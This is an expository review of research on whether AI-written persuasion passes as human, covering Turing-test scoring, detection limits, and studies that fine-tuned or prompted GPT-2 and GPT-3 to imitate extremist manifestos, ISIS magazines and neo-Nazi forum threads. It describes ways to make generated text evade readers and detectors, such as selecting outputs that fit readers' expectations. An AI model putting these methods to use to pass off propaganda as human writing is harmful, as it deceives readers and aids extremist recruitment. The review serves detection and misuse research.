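# Testing Whether AI-Written Persuasion Passes as Human Writing

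## What it means for a text to pass as human

A text *passes* as human when a stated judge, either a person or a program, takes it for human writing about as often as the same judge takes real human writing for human under stated conditions. Most research on persuasive AI measures whether text from a language model changes what people think, while a smaller body of work measures whether anyone can tell that a machine wrote it. Passing matters most in online discussion, where readers often know an author only by a username and take a reply partly as evidence of what other people believe.

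Whether a text passes as human depends heavily on the details, as an invented example shows. Someone on a cooking forum complains that cast-iron pans are more trouble than they are worth, because theirs rusts every week. A person replies, "had this, turned out i was leaving mine wet on the rack. dry it on the hob. it was my nan's and its still going". A language model replies, "Dry it over low heat right after washing and wipe in a little oil. It takes a minute, and the pan will outlast anything non-stick."

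One fooled reader would not show that the second reply passes as human, since a reader who guesses at random is wrong half the time. Even if 70 out of 100 readers think a human wrote it, that result means little until someone has counted how many of them think the same of the reply a human did write. Whether a reader decides to keep the pan is a separate question, about persuasion.

### Passing, credibility and persuasion

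Studies often conflate four properties of a text. Readers may be unable to distinguish it from human writing. A *detector*, a program that classifies texts as human-written or machine-written, may also be unable to do so. Readers may find the text credible, meaning they believe its claims. It may also be persuasive, meaning it moves their views towards the position it argues for. None of these properties guarantees another. For example, a rude, misspelt reply that gets the chemistry of rust wrong could easily pass as human writing without convincing anyone.

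Human judges and programs can classify the same text differently. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a benchmark by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (current version September 2025), reports more than 72,000 judgements on captions, word associations, conversations and three visual tasks. Even simple machine-learning classifiers distinguished human from machine responses better than the human judges did. Most of the language models were old, with ChatGPT-3.5 among the newer ones, but the gap between classifiers and human judges does not depend on the models being good.

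AI-written persuasion can work without passing as human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra that argued for a policy. Among participants who saw no label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Yet 98–99% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI.

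Readers can also find a text credible while believing that an AI wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans policy messages that GPT-4o had written in 2024. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing. Nearly all the readers who were told of an author believed it. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that shift or how accurate readers judged the message to be. Of the readers who were told nothing, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

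An AI system can seem more human while persuading less. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited AI systems to the typing speed and message length of elite debaters. The slowed systems sent about 55 words after a minute and a half, while the unconstrained ones sent nearly 300 words in under a second. Conversation partners rated the slowed systems 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but these systems moved attitudes 4.2 points less than the unconstrained ones and only matched coached debaters. They probably persuaded less because they made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation compared with about 37.

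### Turing's imitation game

The idea of testing a machine by whether people can tell it from a human goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions by typed message. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. His standard was therefore the interrogator's error rate with two human players, and he named no percentage.

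Eight pages later, Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Later writers turned the remaining 30% into a pass mark. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges in a competition, and some people claimed it had passed the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats this as confusing the test with the prediction, because the percentage and the five minutes are fixed in Turing's forecast but adjustable in the test. The competition was also too small to support a claim about average interrogators.

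A pass mark of 30% is too lenient, because an interrogator who picks the right one of two players 70% of the time can clearly detect some difference between them. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) proposes 50% as the natural mark when a human and a machine play side by side, but there is still no agreed way to score the test. Turing was also less optimistic than his famous sentence suggests. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he thought in 1952 that a machine would need at least another hundred years to pass the unrestricted game.

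### Single-text and paired tests

Turing's 1950 game is a *paired test*, in which the judge meets one human and one machine and must pick the human. A perfect imitation would leave judges guessing, so they would pick the machine half the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out that a higher rate is odd, because a perfect copy of human behaviour should not seem more human than humans do. Judges who pick the machine 70% of the time have noticed a real difference but mistaken it for a sign of being human, so the machine can deceive them without being indistinguishable from a human.

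In a *single-text test*, the judge sees one text and says whether a human or a machine wrote it. Turing described a version of this in 1952, with a jury questioning one hidden player at a time. He saw that the test was weak because jurors afraid of looking foolish might answer "machine" every time. A judge who always gives the same answer needs no skill to score 50% when half the texts are human, or 80% when that answer is right for 80% of them.

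This is why the share of machine texts that judges call human means nothing alone. Suppose judges on three cooking forums each call 60% of generated replies human, and each forum supplies equal numbers of real and generated replies:

| Forum | Judges call real replies human | Judges call generated replies human | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 85% | 60% | 62.5% |
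| C | 40% | 60% | 40% |

The generated replies pass on forum A but not on forum B, though one could report that most readers on forum B took them for human. Forum C is another backwards case, because reversing the judges' answers would make them right 60% of the time.

Real results often look like forum B. In the conversations that Zhang and colleagues tested, judges called 53% of the machines' turns human, which falls short of a pass because they called 66% of the human turns human. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found a similar gap in live five-minute chats, where judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and people human 67% of the time.

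### The best possible judge

Judges vary in skill, so it helps to know how well the best possible judge could do. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the standard answer from statistical decision theory. An ideal judge knows, for every possible reply to the cast-iron post, the probability that a person would write it and the probability that the model would. The judge then names whichever source was more likely to produce the text. Even this judge errs whenever the less likely source wrote it.

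The *total variation distance*, or TV, measures how far apart the lotteries are. For every possible text, take the smaller of its two probabilities; add these up and subtract the sum from 1. TV is 0 when the lotteries are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. With equal numbers of human and machine texts,

$$\text{best possible accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{TV}}{2}.$$

A forum with only three possible replies shows how this works. People write the replies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Adding the smaller of the two probabilities for each reply gives 0.7, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.3 and the ceiling on a judge's accuracy is 65%. A judge reaches it by answering "human" to the first reply, "machine" to the third, and guessing at random on the second. No judge can do better, because the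 text holds no further information about its source.

If any judge, human or program, has a true accuracy of 75% on single texts, then TV is at least 0.5, so the two kinds of writing differ. A score of 50% doesn't show that they are the same, because TV could be 0, or it could be 0.9 and the judge doesn't know what to look for.

Paired tests have a higher ceiling on accuracy because the second text gives the judge more information. Sadasivan and colleagues derived this ceiling for a standard measure of detectors, the chance that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. This measure is equivalent to accuracy in a paired test. The survey *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives the ceiling as ½ + TV − TV²/2. A score of 75% in a paired test therefore requires a TV of only about 0.29 and isn't directly comparable with 75% on single texts.

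Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, illustrate a judge's limits with a hypothetical model that repeats one excellent human sentence forever. A person who sees a single output has no reason to object. On this argument, an imperfect judge can show that a model is poor but cannot certify that it is good. They found a milder form of this repetition in a system that wrote news headlines and was set to favour likely words. A classifier that used only crowdworkers' ratings of how typical each headline looked was right about 54% of the time. When it could also use the probability that the model gave to each headline, it was right about 87% of the time. The headlines were fine individually but far too similar as a set.

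More text from the same source also raises the best accuracy a judge can reach. Chakraborty and colleagues proved in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that if the distributions of human and machine text differ at all, the total variation distance between collections of independent samples approaches 1 as the collections grow. If a judge is right on 60% of single replies, whether human or machine, a majority vote over 101 independent replies from one account would identify its author correctly about 98% of the time. Replies from a real account are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a judge's failure to identify one short comment as machine-written is still weak evidence that the account's whole posting history would pass as human.

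### Results close to chance

Judges may be able to tell AI replies from human ones even when their accuracy does not differ significantly from chance. Suppose judges get 55 answers right out of 100 on the cooking forum. A standard test finds no significant difference from guessing, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 65%. The result is therefore consistent both with guessing and with a true accuracy of about two in three. Fewer judgements widen the interval, so a small study is more likely to find no significant difference even when judges can tell the replies apart.

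Showing that a text passes as human requires an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance how large a departure from chance would matter, say five percentage points, and then has to show that the whole confidence interval for the judges' accuracy lies within that margin. Even if judges scored exactly 50%, it would take about 385 independent judgements for a 95% interval to fit between 45% and 55%.

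Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether the effect of labeling a chatbot as an AI was too small to matter for persuasion, with the margin set beforehand at 3.7 points either way. The estimated difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, which is within that margin. Gallegos and colleagues reported only the absence of a significant effect, which is weaker evidence that a label makes no practical difference. Their finding is probably right, but their interval for the AI label against the human label ran from −2.89 to 0.80, so the AI label could have reduced the message's roughly 10-point persuasive effect by almost 3 points.

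### Which humans and which model

Whether a text passes as human depends on which human writing it is compared with. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human prose, because a schoolchild in an exam writes differently from a novelist on a fifteenth draft. Generated replies might pass beside comments from a cooking forum but stand out beside posts by metallurgists.

The machine side varies just as much. A *base model* has learned only to continue text, so after a forum thread it writes what might plausibly come next. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further to follow requests as an assistant. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of texts, such as a forum's old posts. *Few-shot prompting* leaves the model unchanged and puts a few examples in its input. Each of these choices, and even the wording of the prompt, can change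 which texts the machine is likely to produce, and therefore the differences a judge can use to tell them from human writing.

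## Machine text in the style of extremist forums and manifestos

Closed communities such as extremist forums are harder to imitate than cooking forums, because their regulars share slang, coded terms and running jokes that outsiders tend to get wrong. Baele and Brace (2024), in *AI Extremism*, liken this way of writing to a cryptolect, a group's private language. They add that developers typically remove extremist material from the texts a model is first trained on, so the model has less of it to learn from. Researchers were already attempting this kind of imitation in 2019, but the first studies showed none of the results to an independent reader.

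### Four fine-tuned copies of GPT-2

OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for most of 2019 because it feared misuse. During that time it gave access to four research partners, including the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) includes CTEC's findings as an appendix.

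CTEC researchers Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie wanted to know whether a propagandist could train a model on manifestos and have it generate new text with the same ideology. They collected four sets of texts. The white-supremacist set contained manifestos by five men who had carried out or attempted mass shootings, and the jihadist set contained translated speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. The anarchist set included a book and 22 issues of a magazine, and the Marxist-Leninist set contained mostly older political works, including books by Lenin and Mao. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set, running through the texts 500 times.

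Every model received the same short opening phrase. To test whether each model could sustain a line of thought, the researchers used the last sentence of each output as the next prompt, repeated this three times and joined the pieces. They made about 50 of these texts per model, plus several dozen with no prompt.

There is no accepted score for ideology, so CTEC used two stand-ins. One was *tf-idf* (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which measures how distinctive a word is for one text in a collection. In its simplest form,

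$$\text{tf-idf}(t,d) = \mathrm{tf}(t,d) \times \ln\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(t)},$$

where tf is the share of the words in text *d* that are the word *t*, *N* is the number of texts, and df is the number of texts that contain *t*. Suppose someone compares four cooking forums and treats all the posts on each as one text. "Pan" turns up on all four, so the logarithm is zero and so is the score, however often people use the word. "Reseason" makes up 5 words in every 1,000 on the cast-iron forum and never appears on the other three, so it scores 0.005 × ln 4, or about 0.007.

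CTEC listed the ten highest-scoring terms for each model. The fine-tuned models' terms fitted their ideologies, while plain GPT-2's came from all sorts of subjects.

The other stand-in was topic clustering, in which an algorithm finds words that tend to occur together and sorts texts by the groups of words they use. When CTEC used one such algorithm to sort the outputs into four topics, the outputs separated clearly by ideology. A second algorithm separated them less clearly. One of its four word lists is plainly Marxist-Leninist and another is plainly jihadist, but a third consists of words like "say", "time" and "make", which could appear in text of any ideology, and the fourth has "european" and "nation" alongside "anarchist". CTEC acknowledged that the right-wing topic was hard to make out.

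### Why the right topics are not enough

These measures count words and ignore their order. Someone could shuffle every word of an output into nonsense without changing its score.

In a less extreme case from CTEC's own samples, the right-wing model wrote several lines attacking Christianity and imperialism before it returned to its usual targets. CTEC traced the lapse to a manifesto whose author sets out the case against Christianity in order to rebut it. The model had reproduced the vocabulary of the argument but not the author's position. A member of the community would probably stop reading there, even though the text's distinctive terms would still look right.

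The four sets of texts also differ in more than ideology. Translated speeches, magazine articles and decades-old political theory would probably form separate clusters even if their authors shared an ideology. A harder test would compare texts from rival ideologies in the same genre and from the same years. None of the sets came from a forum, so the 2019 results are little evidence of whether GPT-2 could imitate a casual post.

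Copying is also a problem, because a model that repeated its training manifestos word for word would match their distinctive terms almost perfectly. CTEC chose the number of training passes to avoid overfitting, which can lead to such copying, but did not report how much of its model's output repeated the sources.

Solaiman and colleagues used tf-idf for the opposite purpose, training a simple classifier on the scores of single words and word pairs to separate plain GPT-2's output from human-written web text. It was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. When they restricted GPT-2 to the 40 most likely next words at each step, accuracy rose to between 93% and 97%. Even 74% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.48 between the machine text and the human text. Word counts that show two sets of texts are about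 the same things can therefore also show that different writers produced them.

### The Grover detector

CTEC also ran its outputs through Grover, a system other researchers had built to generate and detect machine-written news. Grover had not been exposed to the fine-tuned models' writing. In a small sample, it detected far fewer of their texts than of plain GPT-2's, but still labelled nearly 100% of the human texts correctly.

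This is probably because a detector of this kind learns the quirks of the generators it was trained to detect, and fine-tuning changes those quirks. Solaiman and colleagues found a smaller drop with harmless material. The accuracy of a method that used the original GPT-2 as the detector fell from 83–85% to 76% on output from a copy fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

CTEC found the result somewhat reassuring because, if Grover almost never flags human writing, even one or two flags per hundred texts from the same account are grounds for suspicion. This works only if the *false positive rate*, the share of human texts that a detector wrongly calls machine-written, is well below 1%. A small sample can't establish that, since a detector that wrongly flags none of 50 human texts could still have a false positive rate of nearly 6%.

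Solaiman and colleagues also credited CTEC with confirming that fine-tuning on narrow datasets tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human. CTEC's appendix contains no reader ratings to support this and describes a survey of extremism experts and lay readers as a future project, so the claim seems to have rested on the researchers' own reading of the text.

### GPT-3 and the forum thread

A year later, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*. Fine-tuning GPT-2 had taken them 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine. With GPT-3 they used few-shot prompting instead, and a few posts or paragraphs in the prompt replaced the whole corpus they had needed for fine-tuning.

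Few-shot prompting made it easier to switch an imitation from one ideology to another. Fine-tuning alters a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what it writes. After hundreds of passes over manifestos, GPT-2 wrote everything in the tone and grammar of a manifesto, whatever the prompt. Turning a white-supremacist model into a jihadist one meant finding another corpus and training for another half-day. With few-shot prompting, a user can change the same model's voice by swapping the examples in the prompt.

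The method depends on the model having already learned about the community, as GPT-3 evidently had. When McGuffie and Newhouse asked it about a conspiracy theory, it gave neutral and mostly correct answers. When they put three slanted questions and answers before the same questions, it answered as a believer would. Three examples could hardly have taught it the theory, so they must have mainly changed the point of view of its answers.

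GPT-3 could also switch genre and language. Given the opening paragraph of one real manifesto, it wrote polemics in several styles, including an anarchist one. With two real Russian posts as examples, it could write Russian comments from English descriptions, though with more grammatical mistakes than in English.

The study's forum threads come closest to testing whether machine text passes as human. Unlike a manifesto, in which one author writes at length, a thread has several people who joke, interrupt and disagree. McGuffie and Newhouse used threads from a neo-Nazi forum that closed in 2017, removing everything but the text. They gave GPT-3 snippets because it could not take in a thread that had run for years. GPT-3 continued the threads with replies from invented users who held different views within the same ideology, and it also wrote new topics and opening posts. McGuffie and Newhouse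 worried that one person could use such a model to create the appearance of a large, busy movement, which attracts recruits.

A *reply-continuation test* gives a model a real post or thread and compares what it writes next with what people wrote. McGuffie and Newhouse had a model continue real threads, but they did not compare its output with the replies people had written.

The weakness of the study is that its authors were the only judges. They took each printed example from the first or second attempt at a prompt, which reasonably guards against showing only the best results. But they knew which text was machine-written, used no blind readers, and gave no score. Their conclusion that the text would be believable in far-right communities is an informed opinion, and they ended by recommending a survey to test whether readers would believe such text.

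### The survey of experts

In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, Baele (2024) reported a blind test of this kind that he had run with Naserian and Katz. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to write posts in the style of incel forums, where men who call themselves involuntarily celibate share a misogynist ideology, and paragraphs in the style of Islamic State (ISIS) magazines. According to Baele and Brace, the researchers deliberately limited their time and resources to stay close to what an extremist group could manage.

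The judges were academics with peer-reviewed papers on the language of these groups, a much tougher audience than the general public, whom most surveys use. A guide published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes their two tasks. In the first, they sorted texts into ISIS and non-ISIS, or incel and non-incel, without knowing that a machine had written some of them. They attributed 87% of the fake ISIS paragraphs to ISIS, compared with 86% of the genuine ones. In the second, they knew that a language model had written some of the texts, but they did only slightly better than guessing and had little confidence in their answers.

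In the first task, the fake paragraphs passed as ISIS writing, which is different from passing as human writing. An expert with no reason to suspect a machine will naturally attribute a paragraph full of ISIS themes and vocabulary to ISIS. Topic similarity could therefore account for much of the 87%, as it could for CTEC's clusters. The team had also fine-tuned the model on the same genuine texts, so any phrase the model copied from them would have made its output look more authentic.

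The second task is better evidence about passing as human because the experts had been warned, but "slightly better" than guessing could mean 52% or 60%, which would lead to different conclusions. The CREST guide reports results by evaluation rather than by expert, and doesn't give the total number of either. The margin of error is probably wide, because few academics have published on the language of incels and several answers from one expert are not independent. The guide also gives separate percentages only for ISIS, although Baele's abstract reports high credibility for both kinds of text.

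Later summaries made the result sound stronger. Baele and Brace wrote that experts were "incapable of distinguishing" the fake texts from the genuine ones, though the experts had scored slightly above chance.

### What selection and editing do to a test

The same CREST guide also reports much less impressive results from the model. Even the team's best procedure produced a lot of what they called junk, text that was not credible at first sight. Most of the rest became credible only after a specialist in the group's language made small corrections, for example to muddled geography. Only a small minority was highly credible without changes. The model was good at writing short anecdotes and insults for the group's enemies, but longer texts needed more correction.

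This is hard to reconcile with the 87% figure if the experts saw raw output. The guide describes the survey texts as a random sample but does not specify whether the team drew it before or after sorting and correcting. A random sample of raw output would have included a lot of junk, and experts would have been very unlikely to attribute 87% of it to ISIS. The experts most likely judged texts that a person had already filtered and perhaps edited.

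If so, the survey tested a person and a model working together. That would have been deliberate, since the team designed its procedure around a "human-machine team", but it would also mean that the result doesn't show how often the model passes on its own.

A hypothetical example shows how much human selection and editing can raise a model's apparent success rate. Someone generates 100 replies for the cast-iron forum, discards 60, corrects 30 and leaves 10 unchanged. Readers take 87% of the remaining 40 for human writing, or about 35 replies. If the 60 discarded replies and the 30 corrected ones, before correction, would have fooled nobody, and the 10 unchanged replies passed at the same 87% rate, only about 9 of the original 100 would have passed without human help.

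Selection has a large effect even when nobody changes a word. If a share *p* of a model's outputs is convincing, the chance of finding at least one convincing text among *k* independent outputs is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If one in ten of a model's outputs is convincing, a researcher who looks at two outputs has a 19% chance of finding at least one convincing one, while a researcher who looks at 25 has a 93% chance. CTEC's rule of using the first or second attempt was therefore fairly strict. Solaiman and colleagues describe early surveys of GPT-2's fake news in which researchers at Cornell University had picked the best two or three outputs out of 25. This selection hid some of the differences between larger and smaller models, because even a weak model sometimes produces convincing text.

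A fair test would either leave both the machine and human texts unfiltered or let a specialist pick the best of each. Experts failed to recognise about 14% of the genuine ISIS paragraphs, presumably because some of them are dull or untypical. If a specialist keeps only the machine texts that sound most like ISIS, those texts can seem more typical than the genuine ones.

Which number matters depends on the threat. A group with a willing editor can use the corrected texts, so the important question is how much work they save. CREST's guide argues that this saving is the real danger, because a small staff could produce far more propaganda. That seems plausible to me as an argument about labor costs, but the survey did not measure them.

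 Doing so would mean timing a specialist who sorts and corrects 100 outputs against one who writes from scratch.

The unfiltered number is the relevant one for an account that posts automatically. In a real but uncontrolled case from 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned a language model on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism, and had a bot post its output there. Baele, in the 2026 handbook chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the bot made tens of thousands of posts. He argues that they must have been highly credible, because users took a long time to work out why the board had become so busy.

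That inference is weak. Nobody showed users a mixture of real and generated posts and asked them which were which, so there is no error rate for either kind. People on an anonymous board may also ignore a strange post without believing that a human wrote it. Users did notice the surge in activity, which suggests that a large number of posts can look odd even when each one goes unchallenged.

### Work with later models

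GPT-2 and GPT-3 are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the amount of junk Baele's team discarded doesn't indicate how much a current model would produce. Today's public assistants are difficult to test directly because of their safeguards. Baele and Brace describe a 2023 attempt to get extremist material out of public AI systems, which largely failed for this reason. A refusal doesn't show how well a model could imitate the group, so a poor result from an assistant may reflect its safety training rather than its skill.

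*IYKYK* (2025) tested whether seven instruction-tuned models could identify in-group terms used on Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, and on an incel forum. The best F1 scores, which are high only when a model finds most of the terms and raises few false alarms, were 64.4% for Stormfront and 80.0% for the incel forum. Recognising a term is a different task from using it naturally, but a model that misses part of a group's vocabulary would probably struggle to write like a regular user without examples.

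*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used language-model agents to simulate a whole technology forum on Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit, and compared 30 runs with 30 real 30-day periods. The agents covered 99.6% of the real forum's topics, and the numbers of users and opening posts were about right, but the number of comments, average thread length and average toxicity were not. The agents' opening posts were about 3.8 times as toxic as the real ones, while their comments were slightly less toxic than real comments.

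## Readers judging one text at a time

Ordinary internet users are much easier to recruit than specialists on extremism. Since 2019 researchers have shown thousands of them news stories, tweets and personal profiles one at a time and asked whether a person or an AI wrote each one. On average these readers do little better than guessing, but some are very good at telling the difference.

### Credible news from GPT-2

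One of the earliest surveys asked readers whether they found a text credible, not who wrote it. Kreps and McCain, whose work on GPT-2 appears in the release report by Solaiman and colleagues, gave the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had it continue the story many times and kept the few most readable continuations. Readers found the samples from a mid-sized GPT-2 credible about 66% of the time. Samples from the two largest models scored around 75%, about the same as genuine *Times* articles.

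In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain no longer selected the stories by hand. A program removed stray advertisements, and 200 people per version of GPT-2 each read one story generated from a sentence about a seized North Korean cargo ship. They rated how believable, accurate and clear it was from 1 to 4, and Kreps and McCain rescaled the summed ratings to run from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 from the smallest version to the largest, or roughly 2.7 to 3.0 out of 4 per question. Some readers noticed mistakes but excused them because the story seemed plausible overall.

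Credibility ratings don't show whether readers thought a person wrote the story, because someone can disbelieve a story and still assume that a person made it up. One reader complained that a story made no sense because it had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars, and several suspected "fake news", but nobody wrote that the story had no human author. This is weak evidence that the story passed as human writing, because the survey never mentioned the possibility of machine authorship, and few people would have thought of it in 2019.

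### Stories, news and recipes

Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked readers directly whether a person or a machine had written a text in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. They collected 50 stories, 50 local news articles and 50 recipes written by people, then generated 50 more of each kind with GPT-2 and another 50 with GPT-3. Most texts were a little over 100 words long. Each of 780 crowdworkers read five texts of one kind, some by people and some by one of the models, and rated each text on a four-point scale from definitely human to definitely machine.

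The crowdworkers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine-written text came from GPT-2 and 49.9% when it came from GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%.

These judges tended to answer "human". Their accuracy and the share of machine texts they correctly identified together imply that they called about 64% of texts human, whether GPT-3 or a person had written them. GPT-3 therefore passed with these judges. With 1,950 judgements, the margin of error is roughly two percentage points, which is small enough to make the result meaningful.

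Readers' explanations for their judgments help explain the result. Clark and colleagues sorted 150 explanations and found that nearly half of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or tone, while only a quarter concerned content. GPT-3 had few problems with form. Readers also drew opposite conclusions from the same feature, with some taking spelling mistakes as evidence of a human writer and others as evidence of a machine. GPT-3 wrote about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and one reader thought no machine would understand such a character.

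Brief training helped very little. Clark and colleagues gave 1,170 new people one of three short lessons before the GPT-3 test:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% |
| Three pairs of human and machine texts, with answers | 53% |
| Three single practice texts, with answers | 55% |

Only the practice texts made a significant difference overall, and the difference was not significant within any single kind of text. They also changed how people read, doubling the comments about content. Readers identified about half of GPT-3's texts, up from about 36%, while mistaking only slightly more of the human texts for machine writing.

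Three examples provide little training, though. Solaiman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ippolito and others in which crowdworkers judging GPT-2's text did about as well as chance, while university students who had first worked through examples as a group did much better. Clark and colleagues put the students' accuracy at 71.4%.

### Tweets judged for truth and for authorship

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked 697 respondents to judge both whether tweets were true and whether a person had written them. The 220 tweets covered eleven subjects that attract misinformation, such as vaccines and climate change. GPT-3 had written half of them and Twitter users the other half, and each half contained equal numbers of accurate and false tweets.

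Respondents recognised 63% of the human tweets as human and only 37% of GPT-3's as synthetic. They therefore called 63% of each kind human, so GPT-3's tweets passed the test because respondents did not distinguish them from human ones.

Respondents were more likely to believe GPT-3's tweets than tweets by people, whether the tweets were true or false, although both kinds seemed equally human. They correctly judged 84% of GPT-3's accurate tweets to be true, compared with 72% of the accurate tweets by people. They also recognized slightly fewer of GPT-3's false tweets as false, 89% compared with 92%. Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's tweets were more believable because they were written more clearly.

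Respondents' guesses about who wrote a tweet depended more on whether it was accurate than on who had written it. They judged about two-thirds of the accurate tweets and 60% of the false ones to be human-written, and these rates were almost the same for tweets by GPT-3 and by real users. They seem to have taken falsehood as a weak sign of AI authorship, which could not help them because the survey's AI and human tweets were false equally often. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) found the same tendency with newer models, including GPT-4o. Participants identified 58.6% of the fake AI-written content as AI-written, but only 44.6% of the true AI-written content. Accuracy may therefore make an AI-written reply slightly more likely to pass as human.

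Respondents rated their ability to spot AI text at 2.69 out of 5 beforehand and 1.70 afterwards, when they had not yet been told their scores.

### Cues that mislead

Readers who score 50% may be guessing, or they may be applying rules that don't work. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) found that readers often applied such rules. The researchers collected profiles that people had written for Airbnb, a dating site and a marketplace for freelancers, then fine-tuned GPT-2 or GPT-3 to generate more. Across six experiments, 4,600 people judged 7,600 profiles.

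Accuracy in the three main experiments was between 50% and 52%. Neither a bonus for good scores nor feedback after every answer raised it. But readers agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would predict. If they agreed without being right, they must have shared some wrong ideas about how people write.

The researchers identified these ideas by comparing the features that made readers suspicious with those that distinguished generated profiles from human ones. Readers rightly distrusted nonsense and repetition. They also distrusted grammatical mistakes, long words and unusual word pairs, all of which were more common in the human profiles. They trusted first-person writing and talk of family, which were about equally common in both kinds of profile.

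The profiles contained useful evidence about whether a person or an AI had written them. A separate group of crowdworkers marked profiles as nonsensical or repetitive without judging who had written them. A simple rule based on those marks was right about authorship 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for readers who tried to judge it directly.

A little algebra shows how a bad cue does its damage. Suppose a share *a* of human texts and a share *b* of machine texts contain some cue. Judges answer "human" with probability *h*₁ when they see the cue and *h*₀ when they don't. With equal numbers of human and machine texts,

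$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(a-b)(h_1-h_0)}{2}.$$

In the cast-iron forum example, suppose judges answer "human" for 80% of replies that mention a relative, like the one about the nan's pan, and for 40% of the others. If 30% of the human replies and 30% of the generated replies mention a relative, judges call 52% of each group human. Their accuracy is 50%, and it would stay there however much they relied on mentions of relatives. If 90% of the generated replies mention a relative instead, judges call 76% of the generated replies human but still only 52% of the human ones, and their accuracy falls to 38%.

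The generated replies are easier to tell from human ones in this second case. A judge who knew that relatives appear more often in generated replies, and answered "machine" whenever one appeared, would be right 80% of the time.

Jakesch and colleagues used a program trained on earlier readers' answers to select, from a large pool of generated profiles, those it predicted people would take for human. New readers called 65.7% of the selected profiles human, compared with 51.6% of ordinary generated profiles and 51.7% of those written by people. The researchers achieved this increase by selecting outputs that fit readers' preconceptions about human writing, without improving the models.

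### Readers who know how chatbots write

Most of the judges so far had little experience of machine writing, but Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested some people who had a lot. They hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. The human articles came from publications such as *National Geographic* and the *New York Times*, and each had a machine-written counterpart with the same title and subtitle.

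Russell and colleagues first asked five annotators to judge whether each of 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, was written by a person or by AI. Four annotators either did not use chatbots or never used them for writing, and they did about as well as chance. The fifth, who edited chatbot text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all four also did well on the same articles. The first high score could have been luck, but four more from people recruited for their experience are hard to explain that way.

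The difference is clearest in how often each group of judges called human and machine texts human:

| Judges and texts | Human texts called human | Machine texts called human |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues: 390 crowdworkers, GPT-3 | 64% | 64% |
| Spitale and colleagues: 697 respondents, GPT-3 tweets | 63% | 63% |
| Jakesch and colleagues: 600 participants, selected profiles | 52% | 66% |
| Russell and colleagues: four inexperienced readers, GPT-4o | 48% | 43% |
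| Russell and colleagues: five experienced readers, GPT-4o | 96% | 7% |

The five experienced readers judged 300 articles in all, without feedback on their answers. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro wrote half of the articles. For some of these, the researchers paraphrased the text or prompted the model to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. The readers' majority vote was wrong about only one article, which o1-pro had written and they labelled as human.

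Majority voting makes the panel more accurate than its individual members. If five independent judges each catch 93% of machine texts, their majority catches 99.7%. Individual panel members were right about 91% of the time on average across all 300 articles, which is still far above anything the crowdworkers achieved.

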